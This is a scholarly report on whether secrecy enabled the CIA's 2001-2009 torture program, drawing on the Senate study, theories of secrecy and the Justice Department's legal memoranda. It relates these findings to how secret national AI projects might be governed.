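# Secrecy and Norm Violation in Security Programs: The CIA Interrogation Program and Secret National AI Projects

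## The torture ban, official secrecy and the CIA program in outline

From 2001 to 2009, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and used violence to make some of them talk. The best-known method was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a bound prisoner's face until he feels he is drowning. The United States had promised by treaty never to torture and had made torture a crime. Most of the officials and legislators who oversaw the CIA learned what it was doing late, were given a false account, or found out from newspapers.

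The CIA program bears on whether secrecy makes it easier for a state institution to break a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct that people expect each other to follow, whether or not it is written into law. The same question applies to secret national AI projects. A government could run or direct an effort to build the most advanced artificial intelligence while hiding the project's existence, progress or rules from the public and from most of its own officials. No such project has left a record like the CIA's, so much of the evidence has to come from the CIA program.

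### The ban

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as intentionally causing someone severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing or intimidating. The act counts as torture only if a public official carries it out, instigates it or at least acquiesces in it. Pain that comes only from lawful punishment does not count.

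Under Article 2(2) of the UN Convention against Torture, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, including war, the threat of war and any other public emergency. Article 2(3) rules out superior orders as a justification too. The UN Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the treaty, describes the ban as absolute and non-derogable, which means that no state may suspend it in an emergency. Article 16 also obliges states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment short of torture, but the express rule against invoking exceptional circumstances applies only to torture. A government under pressure therefore has a reason to argue that its methods fall short of torture.

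The treaty came into force for the United States on 20 November 1994. Article 4 requires every member state to make torture a crime, and Congress did so in the *Torture* chapter of the federal criminal code, sections 2340 to 2340B. The chapter covers anyone acting under color of law (with official authority, real or claimed) who tortures or tries to torture a person in their custody or control outside the United States. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or death or life imprisonment if the victim dies. Congress added conspiracy to the offense on 26 October 2001, less than six weeks after the president authorized the CIA to detain people.

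The American statute defines torture more narrowly than the treaty does. The offender must have "specifically intended" severe pain, and mental suffering counts only if it amounts to prolonged harm from a listed cause, such as a threat of imminent death or a procedure designed to disrupt the senses profoundly. Those conditions gave lawyers room to argue about what counted as torture. Prosecutors have rarely tested them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Prosecution of Overseas Torture*, the first conviction of a foreign national under the statute came in 2025, for torture in Gambia in 2006.

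### What it means to internalize a norm

A law can exist without affecting what anyone does. In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, the legal scholar Harold Koh (1999) distinguished four ways in which conduct can match a rule. It may match by coincidence, or people may conform to the rule when that is convenient, comply with it to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, or obey it because it has become part of their own values. A driver doing 100 miles an hour who brakes at the sight of a police car is complying, while one who keeps to the limit on an empty road has internalized the norm and is obeying. Koh did not have secrecy in mind, but the example fits it closely, because outsiders cannot easily see whether people in a secret program are following the rules.

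Koh's theory of transnational legal process describes how a state moves from the first driver to the second in three steps. The first is interaction, in which campaigners, officials, courts or other governments bring a dispute about the norm to a forum. The second is interpretation, in which the forum decides what the norm requires in that case. The third is internalization, in which the state adopts that interpretation in its own statutes, court rulings and office procedures. Each time the cycle repeats, compliance should depend less on outside pressure.

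In *Why Transnational Law Matters*, Koh (2006) applied the scheme to torture. He noted that federal courts had treated torture as a violation of the law of nations since 1980, that Congress had recently barred cruel treatment of anyone in US custody, and that President George W. Bush had conceded that a president cannot order torture. Koh still thought it an open controversy whether the government had really given up torture. Jamie Mayerfeld observed in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* that officials worded their statements carefully. They accepted that the law prohibits torture but avoided saying that it binds the president.

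Inside the CIA, the norm against torture looked well established on paper. The evidence comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), usually called the Senate study, which is the fullest public account of the program. It quotes a CIA operations handbook, updated in October 2001, that barred officers from taking part in or encouraging interrogation by force, torture or "extremely demeaning indignities". In 1988 the head of CIA operations had told the committee that the agency rejected physical abuse because it was wrong and had proved ineffective. The first reason is obedience in Koh's terms, but the second is a calculation that no longer holds once someone persuades the agency that abuse works.

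Some of the CIA's earlier conduct, however, conflicted with the norm against torture. A 1963 CIA manual set out coercive techniques including sensory deprivation, threats and pain, and in the same decade the agency confined a Soviet defector, Yuri Nosenko, for three years and subjected him to some of them. It is therefore hard to say how firmly the agency held the norm by 2001. This uncertainty matters because secrecy cannot have eroded a norm that the agency had never fully accepted.

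### How official secrecy works

US secrecy has several layers, and all of them covered the CIA program. The outermost is classification, the legal marking of information whose disclosure officials judge harmful to national security. Presidents set the rules by executive order. The three levels are Confidential, for information whose disclosure could be expected to cause damage; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage. To see a document, a person needs a clearance at its level and a "need to know", meaning a task that requires it.

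Compartments restrict access further, so that even people with a Top Secret clearance can see the material in a compartment only if their names are on an access list. The Senate study's summary still shows the old markings: "TOP SECRET", then a blacked-out stretch where the names of compartments go, then "NOFORN", which bars release to foreign nationals. *State Secrets that Aren't Secret*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a program that the CIA classified at the highest level and then restricted even among holders of the highest clearance.

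The executive orders in force during those years forbade officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of the law. That rule depends on motive, and an official can nearly always cite another one, such as protecting an allied government that hosts a prison. POGO instead proposes forbidding classification that has the effect of concealing crimes or severe human rights violations, whatever the motive.

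Further rules govern covert action, which is activity abroad in which the government intends its role to stay unacknowledged. Under the National Security Act, the president must approve each covert action in a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A memorandum of notification records a significant change to an earlier finding. No finding may authorize a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute. The president therefore could not lawfully have approved torture through a finding, so the legality of approving the methods depended on whether they counted as torture.

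The president must also notify Congress, ordinarily by reporting to the full House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may notify only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Even fewer members received details of the CIA's interrogations. Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, told the Senate that the only members of its committee who received them before September 2006 were the chairman and vice chairman.

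### The program from 2001 to 2009, and the study of it

On 17 September 2001, six days after al-Qaida's attacks on New York and Washington, President Bush signed a memorandum of notification allowing the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a continuing, serious threat of violence to Americans or were planning terrorism. The memorandum did not mention interrogation. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, wrote in her foreword to the committee's study that the 2001 authorities did not "contemplate coercive interrogations". That is an inference from the memorandum's silence, but the CIA's planning that autumn supports it. Headquarters told its stations that any detention site would have to meet American standards for prisoners of war, and later American prison standards, with interrogation methods of a kind that US courts accept.

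The planning ended when US and Pakistani forces captured Abu Zubaydah in March 2002. The CIA wrongly believed he was a senior member of al-Qaida and, with the president's approval, flew him to a secret site, which POGO places in Thailand. In July the CIA asked the Justice Department to approve a list of what it called enhanced interrogation techniques. Two contract psychologists had adapted them from those used at a military school that prepares American personnel for abuse by captors. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, approved ten of the techniques in writing on 1 August.

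Interrogators began using the techniques on Abu Zubaydah on the morning of 4 August 2002, after keeping him in isolation for 47 days without questioning him. They waterboarded him that evening and continued the interrogation almost around the clock until 23 August. The first use of the techniques is usually dated to 4 August, but POGO reports that one of the psychologists had used nudity and sleep deprivation on him from mid-April, well before any written approval.

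The program grew quickly. In September 2002 the CIA opened a site that the Senate study calls COBALT. A detainee chained half-naked to a concrete floor died there that November, probably of cold. The agency's inspector general, its internal investigator, learned of the program only after the death. Fifty-three people entered CIA custody in 2003. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted at least 119 detainees in all. The CIA used the techniques on at least 39 of them, and at least 26 of the 119 did not meet the president's standard for detention.

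These are minimum figures, because the CIA never compiled a complete list. Its directors spoke of fewer than 100 detainees. In January 2009, after briefing the director, Michael Hayden, on a higher count, a CIA officer emailed himself the instruction he had received: "the number is 98". The CIA later answered that the discrepancy was not "substantively meaningful".

Only six of the 119 detainees entered CIA custody after 2004. By then press disclosures, reluctant host countries and court rulings were constraining the program, and on 6 September 2006 President Bush publicly acknowledged it. The CIA last used the techniques on 8 November 2007 and held nobody after April 2008. President Barack Obama officially ended the program on 22 January 2009 and limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual.

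The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to study the program. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records but interviewed no one, because the Justice Department had a criminal investigation open and the CIA would not compel its people to talk. The committee's Republican members gave this as their reason for withdrawing from the study. The committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6 on 13 December 2012 and released the findings and summary on 9 December 2014. The National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014) puts the published part at over 500 pages. The full text, at more than 6,700 pages, remained classified.

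A study built this way is strong on what officials wrote and when, but weaker on what they intended, which interviews might have revealed. In its written response, the CIA (2013) contested many of the findings. It took no position on whether interrogators could have obtained the same intelligence by other means, one of the most disputed questions, and called the answer unknowable. Neither the study's limits nor the CIA's objections put the basic chronology in doubt.

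### Three ways to connect the secrecy and the violation

The program was secret and it broke the ban. That leaves open which of the two, if either, produced the other.

Secrecy may have made the violation possible by keeping it from people who would have stopped it. This account fits a CIA email of July 2003, according to which the White House worried that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he heard what was going on. If the account is right, the abuse should decrease as more people learn of it, and secret programs should break more norms than comparable open ones.

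Alternatively, the violators may have chosen secrecy. The CIA decided against holding Abu Zubaydah at a US military base partly because it would then have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits prisoners of war. If so, secrecy is more a symptom than a cause, and officials who lose one hiding place will look for another, or for a legal opinion that serves the same purpose.

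The abuse and the secrecy may instead both follow from decisions by senior officials. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Torture Investigation* (2024), which covers this inquiry and an earlier Senate inquiry, concludes that the abuse of detainees came from "deliberate decisions by senior U.S. officials". The CIA maintained that the White House had dictated the limits on briefing Congress, while admitting that it was comfortable with them. If leaders wanted both the interrogation methods and the secrecy, disclosure should change little until they change their minds or lose office. Similar abuse should also turn up in less secret places under the same leadership.

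The dates alone are not enough to choose between these three accounts. The president authorized secret detention more than ten months before the first approved use of the techniques, which counts against a simple account in which officials decided on torture and then sought secrecy to hide it. But by late 2001 or early 2002, CIA lawyers were already studying possible defenses for officials who tortured, and the CIA avoided the Red Cross four months before the waterboarding began. Each account could also be partly true. Leaders may have chosen secrecy, and the program may then have gone further because of it than they had foreseen.

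The difference between these accounts affects how a secret national AI project should be governed. If secrecy itself loosens norms, such a project is dangerous even under well-meaning leaders, and the remedy is to let more people see what it does. If leaders' decisions are the main cause of violations, openness helps less than limits on what those leaders may order. This report therefore examines whether the documents, the sequence of disclosures, the statistical studies and the histories of other secret programs fit one of the three accounts better than the other two.

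## Theories of how secrecy weakens or protects a norm

The simplest theory is that people behave worse when they expect nobody to find out. A small model makes this more precise. Suppose that an official violates a norm when

B > pC + M

Here B is the benefit the official expects from the violation, p is the chance of exposure, C is the harm to the official if exposed, and M is the moral discomfort of doing something the official believes is wrong. The model is only illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for the CIA.

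Suppose B = 10, C = 40 and M = 5. In an open agency, where p is 0.5, the right-hand side is 20 + 5 = 25, so the official holds back. In a secret agency, where p is 0.1, it is 4 + 5 = 9, so the official goes ahead. If M is 12 instead, the right-hand side is 32 in the open agency and 16 in the secret one, and the official holds back in both. With these values of B and C, secrecy changes an official's decision if and only if M is below 6.

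In Koh's terms, pC is the part of good conduct that comes from compliance and M is the part that comes from obedience. Secrecy directly reduces only pC, so it should matter most where an institution has internalized a norm only shallowly. This can be tested by comparing two equally secret agencies, which should behave differently if one has internalized the norm more deeply.

### Deep secrets, shallow secrets and the cost of exposure

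How far p falls depends on the kind of secret. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) distinguished deep secrets, which outsiders do not suspect exist, from shallow secrets, which outsiders know someone is keeping. Outsiders can request documents or question officials about a shallow secret, but they have no reason to ask about a deep one. Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it to private dealings such as contracts, and turned it into a scale. A state secret is deeper when fewer people know of it, when those people are more alike, and when they know less about it and learn it later. Its depth also depends on how one describes the secret. In 2002 the public knew that the United States was pursuing terrorists, but hardly anyone knew that it was waterboarding a detainee.

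Deep secrecy can also backfire on the people who rely on it. The public is more likely to feel duped by an unexpected revelation, so exposure of a deep secret may do them more harm. If C rises from 40 to 60 in the example, the official with M = 5 holds back even in secret, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. Dissenters inside a deep secret also have few colleagues to complain to, and may go straight to the press. Pozen thinks this explains why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's secret surveillance program. Pozen still judges deep secrecy the more dangerous kind, because only the good faith of the people keeping the secret connects them to the public.

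In *Illegal Secrets*, Jenny-Brooke Condon (2014) replied that shallow secrets can shield illegal conduct just as well. Once outsiders know that a program exists, the government can still withhold the details that would show whether it is lawful, while leaking details that suit it. Courts have let the CIA withhold documents about waterboarding as an "intelligence method" without asking whether the method was legal. Exposure deters only if it reaches people who can impose consequences. The program's chronology gives Condon some support, since the CIA last used its techniques fourteen months after President Bush publicly acknowledged the program.

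The political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that elections, public opinion and public debate all depend on information that state secrecy removes. Laws that require openness do not solve this, because only the executive can judge how much harm a disclosure would do, and relying on its judgment is like "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Legislators and judges can inspect secrets on the public's behalf, but Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) observed that they lack both the relevant information and the ability to assess the likely harm. Ross Bellaby's *The ethics of whistleblowing* (2017) added that briefing legislators creates another layer of people whose work voters cannot see. Sagar concluded that democracies in practice depend on leaks. If so, p depends largely on the consciences of individual officials and the decisions of newspapers,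 and an agency's formal oversight may be a poor guide to it.

### Legal reasoning that few people read

An official who is unsure whether a method is lawful can ask for a legal opinion. A favorable opinion lowers C, because prosecutors may hesitate to charge someone who relied on it. It may also lower M, by assuring the official that the method is not really torture. If an opinion cuts C from 40 to 8, the official with M = 5 uses the method even without secrecy, because 4 + 5 is less than 10. A legal opinion can therefore have the same effect as secrecy. It may also depend on secrecy, since a badly argued opinion is more likely to survive if few people read it.

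Legal argument may still be useful in secret. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), Ashley Deeks defended requiring officials to give reasons for classified decisions. Writing reasons down takes time and forces officials to gather facts and consider objections. Colleagues in other agencies can criticize the result and will expect similar decisions in similar cases. Officials also ask themselves how their reasons would look if the *Washington Post* printed them. Deeks compared secret reasons with no reasons at all, and accepted that public reasons are almost always better.

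The benefits of giving reasons in secret depend heavily on who reads them. Deeks conceded that giving reasons constrains officials only weakly when the readers have little room to object or when they think much as the writer does. Writers who feel sure that their reasons will stay hidden for years may also take less care. Pozen worries about groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically.

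Deeks's own example of failure is the Office of Legal Counsel memoranda that approved the interrogation techniques. Jack Goldsmith, who decided to withdraw the "torture memos" as head of that office in 2004, wrote that they showed an "unusual lack of care and sobriety". Deeks also cited Mary DeRosa and Mitt Regan, who attributed the poor reasoning to the exclusion of agencies that knew the subject. The episode includes evidence against both sides. Executive officials relied on the memoranda for several years, which suggests that having few readers protected them. But Goldsmith was an insider reading in secret, so criticism inside the executive branch did eventually have an effect.

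It is also unclear how much of this reasoning needed to be secret. Woods (2018) weighed the costs of openness in *The Transparency Tax* and concluded that the public can demand maximal transparency about what the law requires. Lawyers could have argued in public over whether waterboarding is torture without naming a prisoner or a prison. The best counterargument is that a prisoner who knows the limits can prepare for them, but this is a reason to hide the list of approved methods rather than the government's reading of the statute.

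### Leaving out the people who would object

Pozen illustrates the effect of exclusion with an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know about the plot, they are likely to share a background and a sense of what is permissible. If several Justice Department lawyers also learn of it, they will probably object and take their objection to other officials, because their main duty is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. Telling a handful of lawyers could therefore stop the plot, so on Pozen's account the variety of people who know matters as well as the number.

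The model describes one official deciding alone, but a real program needs many people, and M differs from one to the next. Compartments let its organizers choose participants whose M is low and exclude the colleague whose M is 12. An agency can therefore violate a norm that most of its people have internalized. The White House's reported worry about how Colin Powell would react fits this mechanism better than it fits simple fear of public exposure, because Powell was a senior official in the administration.

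The United States also screened foreign governments as possible partners, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Security-Civil Liberties Trade-offs* (2018), which draws on a dataset of international cooperation with the CIA's program. It preferred governments that weighed security against civil liberties as it did, because they needed less persuasion and a government that refused might have leaked the request.

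Secrecy may also lower M in the people who remain. Bellaby draws on psychological research to argue that members of closed groups lose the outside reference points they would otherwise use to judge their conduct. They come to see criticism as betrayal and to believe they owe outsiders little, so harm becomes normal and then escalates. Suppose an official begins with M = 7 and holds back even in secret, because 4 + 7 is more than 10. If a few years in a compartment lower M to 5, the official goes ahead, even though the chance and consequences of exposure haven't changed. This would help explain how a program spreads or worsens, but it explains less about how the CIA's began, because interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah on the first day they used the approved techniques.

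### The publicity test and the loss of public argument

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1795, in a formula quoted by Pozen, that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its "maxim", the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. This test is hypothetical, so officials need not publish everything they do, but it rules out any policy that would fail if the people affected knew its principle.

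Taken literally, the test rules out too much. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska 2022) gives the example of police, who cannot infiltrate a gang if they announce beforehand where they will place their undercover officers. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the resulting dilemma for democracies: citizens should be able to approve what their government does, but some policies they might well approve would stop working if officials disclosed them to seek that approval.

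Thompson and Amy Gutmann proposed that a government may hide the details of a policy as long as citizens know the general policy, know that it has secret details, and can review those details afterward. For example, the police can tell the public that they use undercover officers without naming any. Sagar applied the rule to secret prisons, where a president would need the public's approval for having such prisons in general but would not have to discuss any particular one. Sagar doubted that the rule would restrain anyone, because explaining why something must be secret can give the secret away. The executive would decide when an explanation would reveal too much, and would offer only very general reasons.

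Sagar's objection is strong for many secret policies but weaker for torture. Americans could decide whether their government may torture prisoners without knowing about any CIA operation, and Congress had already banned it in a public statute. The CIA program therefore fails Gutmann and Thompson's test at the general level, unless its methods fell short of torture, as government lawyers maintained in secret opinions.

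Those opinions also show how secrecy impairs Koh's transnational legal process. In a secret program, no prisoner or campaigner can bring a dispute before a court or any other forum. Government lawyers still interpret the norm, but nobody argues the other side, and the agency may then build their reading into its instructions and training. An institution could thus internalize a distorted version of the norm and sincerely believe that it is obeying. Deeks cites an analysis by Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison that says the executive is constrained not only by courts but also by the legal norms its lawyers have internalized and by officials' expectation that they will have to explain themselves publicly. Secrecy weakens that expectation, so restraint depends more on the lawyers' internalized norms.

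### Secrecy as evidence that the norm still binds

Governments do not usually hide conduct they think they can defend, so several scholars treat concealment as a sign that a norm is strong. Michael Poznansky's *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) argues that the rule against intervening in other states helps explain why leaders overthrow foreign governments covertly. Leaders who lack a legal justification fear that an open violation would damage their credibility. The rule does not stop them from intervening, but it leads them to hide the intervention and keeps them from claiming a right to it.

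Dozens of states, many of them liberal democracies, cooperated with the CIA program, and most scholars concluded that the war on terror had badly damaged the norm against torture. Vincent Keating objected in *The anti-torture norm and cooperation in the CIA black site programme* (2016) that they had looked only at whether states cooperated, not at how. Keating's shorter essay, *CIA Black Sites and the Anti-Torture Norm* (2015), used the Senate study to show how hard the CIA had to work to maintain this cooperation. The agency paid large sums and continually had to calm diplomatic trouble. While the program was still secret, the CIA's station chief in Thailand repeatedly intervened to keep a site open against domestic political opposition. CIA lawyers warned against using countries whose courts might take a different view of the agency's practices. After the *Washington Post* described the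 prisons in 2005, several governments immediately ordered their sites closed.

This evidence shows that the norm made torture harder to carry out, but it is less clear that the host governments had internalized the norm. Governments that take money to host a secret prison and close it when a newspaper finds out are behaving like an official with a high C and a low M in the model. Koh would call that compliance at most. Secrecy can defeat a norm that works mainly through fear of exposure, so Keating may be right that the norm remained strong, and secrecy may still have made the violation possible. The Thai opposition is the best evidence of internalization because it arose before the public knew about the prison, though some of the opponents may have feared a leak.

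*Regime of torture* (2024) disputes the common view among international relations scholars that the norm recovered once the program closed. It describes the continued detention of former CIA prisoners at Guantánamo Bay as a deliberate effort to keep them incommunicado so that evidence of the worst abuses never comes out.

Secrecy might also protect a norm by denying other governments an example to follow, since a hidden violation leaves the public rule as it was. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicizing a violation can do harm if it persuades other states that a rule is weaker than they had believed. They drew on cases of nuclear proliferation, where a state that learns of its rivals' cheating may start to cheat too. By this reasoning, an American government that tortured openly would have given others a precedent and invited them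 to dispute whether the ban on torture should be absolute.

The CIA program is a poor case for this argument. The partner states' security services were among the most likely imitators, and they knew about the program. Open dispute also does not always weaken a norm. *Contesting the International Illegitimacy of Torture* (2014) examines how the Bush administration failed to get other states to accept its preferences as legitimate. The argument fits better where a violator has no partners and the evidence is likely to stay hidden.

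### Candor and cooperation

Confidentiality can also improve officials' decisions. Mokrosinska cites studies of the European Council of Ministers and Swiss parliamentary debates which found that negotiators behind closed doors speak more frankly, compromise more readily and produce better arguments. This could help a norm, because an official who thinks a proposed method is torture may find it easier to say so in a private meeting than in front of cameras, where colleagues would have to defend their positions.

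Pozen answers that candor requires only a shallow secret, one that outsiders know exists. The justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private without hiding that they meet, and they seem to reason well enough. Candor also does little to protect a norm if nobody in the room wants to defend it, as can happen when a program's organizers exclude the people likely to object.

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson argued that confidentiality can help enforce international rules. A government may have intelligence that another state is breaking a rule but refuse to publish it for fear of revealing how it found out. If an international body can keep the intelligence secret, the government is more willing to share it, and the body can act on the violation. The CIA's secrecy differed in that it protected the interrogators rather than a government reporting a violation.

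Secret agreements between states need not be sinister either. Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, reported that most of the known ones are consistent with the UN Charter, and that some advance its purposes. It is hard to know whether the same is true of those still secret. Leakers and journalists look for scandal, which should make the known agreements worse than average, but governments may also guard their worst agreements most closely.

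Poland shows the limit of the argument that secrecy helps states cooperate. Its leaders saw the alliance with the United States as a guarantee against Russia, and Mokrosinska reports that the government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had held prisoners there, calling secrecy necessary for national security. Secrecy probably did make it easier for Poland to cooperate, but that cooperation meant taking part in a program of torture.

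### Predictions for the CIA program

The table sets out what the CIA record should contain if each theory is right, and what evidence would count against it.

| Theory | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy lowers the risk of exposure | Officials discuss leaks and prosecution when they choose sites and methods; abuse declines as more people learn of it | The same leaders approve similar methods where outsiders can see them |
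| Few people read the legal reasoning | Opinions fail soon after new and independent lawyers read them | Independent lawyers reach the same conclusions |
| Organizers exclude objectors | Access lists omit known skeptics, who object once they find out | Skeptics know early and go along |
| Public justification disappears | The agency adopts its own lawyers' reading of the ban and changes it only when courts or Congress intervene | Public rulings leave its practice as it was |
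| Closed groups lose their inner resistance | Staff who were at first distressed grow used to the methods, which become harsher | The harshest treatment comes first, or objections grow with time |
| The norm still binds | Officials deny torture and use euphemisms; partners demand payment and withdraw when exposed | Officials defend torture by that name and pay no price |
| Secrecy prevents imitation and open dispute | Support for the ban holds until disclosure and then weakens | Partners copy the methods in secret, or disclosure leads to stricter rules |
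| Confidentiality improves candor | Insiders argue frankly about legality and results, and change course on the evidence | Managers ignore or punish dissent |

Concealment and the withdrawal of partners after exposure fit both the claim that secrecy lowered the risk and the claim that the norm still had force, so they cannot separate the theories. How American officials reacted to exposure is more informative. If they stopped, fear of exposure probably explains much of their behavior. If they began to defend in public what they had hidden, a possibility that the sociologist Lisa Stampnitzky has studied in this case, leaders' decisions mattered more.

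These theories are hard to test. Pozen points out that researchers can study a deep secret only after it has come out, and cannot know how it compares with secrets that never come out. The CIA program might be unusual among secret programs because so many people eventually learned of it.

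## Lawyers, inspectors and dissenters inside the executive branch

Nearly everything the public knows about how the CIA program got past the executive branch's own checks comes from the Senate study. The reliability of that evidence depends partly on how the committee's staff gathered it.

### The Senate study as evidence

Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the study after reviewing the six million pages at a building the CIA had leased. The records included operational cables, internal emails, briefing materials and contracts. The full study has about 38,000 footnotes. Military Times' *Torture report provided rare public accountability for CIA* (2015) described this use of internal papers as particularly unusual, because congressional committees nearly always correct the CIA in private. The officers who wrote the cables and emails did not expect senators to read them, so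 these documents are good evidence of what people knew at the time.

The collection lacks about 9,400 CIA documents that, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the White House withheld while it considered claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep internal advice confidential. The White House never answered the committee's requests for the documents, which may include some of the best evidence of what the president and his advisers knew.

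Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) argued against the study in *Minority Views*, on behalf of six of the committee's Republicans. The staff at first asked for the emails of only 64 people, although the program lasted eight years and involved hundreds of government employees. The committee also voted without first giving the intelligence agencies a draft to check. The minority thought there was time to interview witnesses, because the Justice Department had closed its criminal investigation in August 2012, more than three months before the vote. Three months was too short for a full round of interviews, but the staff could have put the harshest findings to a few of the people concerned. Saxby Chambliss, the vice chairman, complained in the Congressional Record (2014) that the committee had relied on "a cold documentary record".

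The CIA agreed with much of this in its June 2013 response, which it has released under the Freedom of Information Act (CIA, 2025). It blamed the study's flaws on the lack of interviews and on the staff's unfamiliarity with how the agency uses intelligence. It also admitted that its reviewers had been unable to check the whole text and had concentrated on the study's 20 conclusions and the part about the value of the intelligence.

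Dianne Feinstein answered in her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's study that the staff had drawn on interviews by the CIA's inspector general and oral history program, and on earlier testimony to the committee. This is a good answer for 2003 and 2004, when the inspector general's investigators questioned officials soon after the events, but a weaker one for later years. The officials the study criticizes could reply to its conclusions only through the CIA's comments, after the committee had approved the text.

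Some of the minority's complaints led to corrections. The original study stated that the inspector general had "uncovered" the use of unauthorized techniques on a detainee. He had only reported disputed allegations, so the committee changed the wording. Such corrections affect how confidently the study describes misconduct, but they leave its account of who learned what, and when, mostly unchanged.

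The CIA also found the charge of systematic deception implausible, because such deception would have required "a years-long conspiracy among CIA leaders at all levels". But false information can spread without a conspiracy. The officers who ran the program supplied most of the facts about it, and the superiors and lawyers who repeated those facts had little to check them against. Some evidence does suggest intent, such as the instruction to keep the number of detainees at 98. But the study provides much stronger evidence that officials outside the program received wrong information than that the people who supplied it meant to deceive.

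### The president and the cabinet

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no CIA record that the agency had briefed President Bush on the specific interrogation techniques before April 2006. By then the CIA had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees known to have undergone them. George Tenet and Porter Goss, who directed the agency in those years, both told the inspector general that they had not briefed the president. When the CIA did brief Bush, he was uncomfortable with the image of a detainee chained to the ceiling in a diaper.

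Bush wrote in his autobiography that he had discussed the techniques with Tenet in 2002 and personally approved them before interrogators used them on Abu Zubaydah. John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, disputes this in his own memoir. The CIA told the committee that its own records on the point were incomplete. Nobody has settled the disagreement. It matters because, if Bush is right, secrecy did not keep the most important decision-maker from knowing about the techniques. Even if he is wrong, he knew about the secret detention from the start.

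The White House directed that the secretaries of state and defense not be told the program's details, and they did not learn them until September 2003. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, complained that he and Colin Powell had been "cut out" of the National Security Council's coordination. The CIA also told US ambassadors not to discuss the program with the State Department. In two countries where it was negotiating for new prisons, it asked local officials not to tell the American ambassador, although a federal statute requires agencies to keep ambassadors fully informed. Two US secretaries of state did not know where the prisons were, even though the host countries' political leaders generally knew about them.

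Senior officials reconsidered the program once, in the summer of 2003. The president and the White House had publicly promised humane treatment of prisoners, and the CIA, unsure whether it still had political support, asked for a fresh authorization. On 29 July it briefed selected members of the National Security Council, warning in its slides that ending the program would "result in loss of life, possibly extensive". The members reauthorized the program. Powell and the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had not yet learned the details, and nobody had independently tested the claim about lives. Officials also later disputed exactly what the participants had committed to. In a letter to Tenet a year later, the Justice Department (2004) objected that the inspector general's account of Attorney General John Ashcroft's remarks at the meeting was ambiguous.

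The CIA replies that the White House decides who needs to know about a covert action, and that the agency briefed the people the White House chose. This is a good defense on the exclusion of Powell and Rumsfeld, because that secrecy was imposed from above. It does not cover the July briefing, where the listeners knew about the program and the CIA's unsupported warning probably influenced them more than secrecy did.

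### The Office of Legal Counsel

In April 2002, soon after Abu Zubaydah's capture, the CIA asked OLC what the torture statute prohibited. The agency described him as one of al-Qaida's highest-ranking members, according to Margolis (2010), a senior Justice Department official's memorandum on the conduct of the lawyers involved. On 1 August, OLC issued two memoranda, both signed by its head, Jay Bybee. One approved the ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, and the other interpreted the torture statute in general terms for the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales.

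Very few people were in a position to object. According to POGO's *Closely Held Contrivances* (2021), only a handful of Justice Department officials knew of the program, including Ashcroft, Bybee and Bybee's deputies John Yoo and Patrick Philbin. A small White House circle, including Gonzales and David Addington, the vice president's counsel, directed the work. Yoo, the main author, had argued for very broad presidential war powers in a 1996 article. The State Department took no part, despite its considerable expertise in the international law on prisoners.

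The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers for misconduct, later concluded that the restrictions "added to the failure to identify the major flaws" in the memoranda. The restrictions seem to have been only part of the cause. More readers would probably have caught some of the errors, but the White House had also found an author whose published views favored the answer it wanted. The Office of Professional Responsibility also found that Yoo and Bybee had committed misconduct, but other department officials overruled it for applying too high a standard.

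CIA lawyers had already discussed one of the general memorandum's arguments in their study of defenses for officials who tortured. Their draft of November 2001 described "a novel application of the necessity defense", the claim that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The CIA insists, plausibly, that "novel" was a warning, because no US court had accepted such a defense. OLC nonetheless told the White House in its memorandum that necessity or self-defense might justify methods that violated the torture statute.

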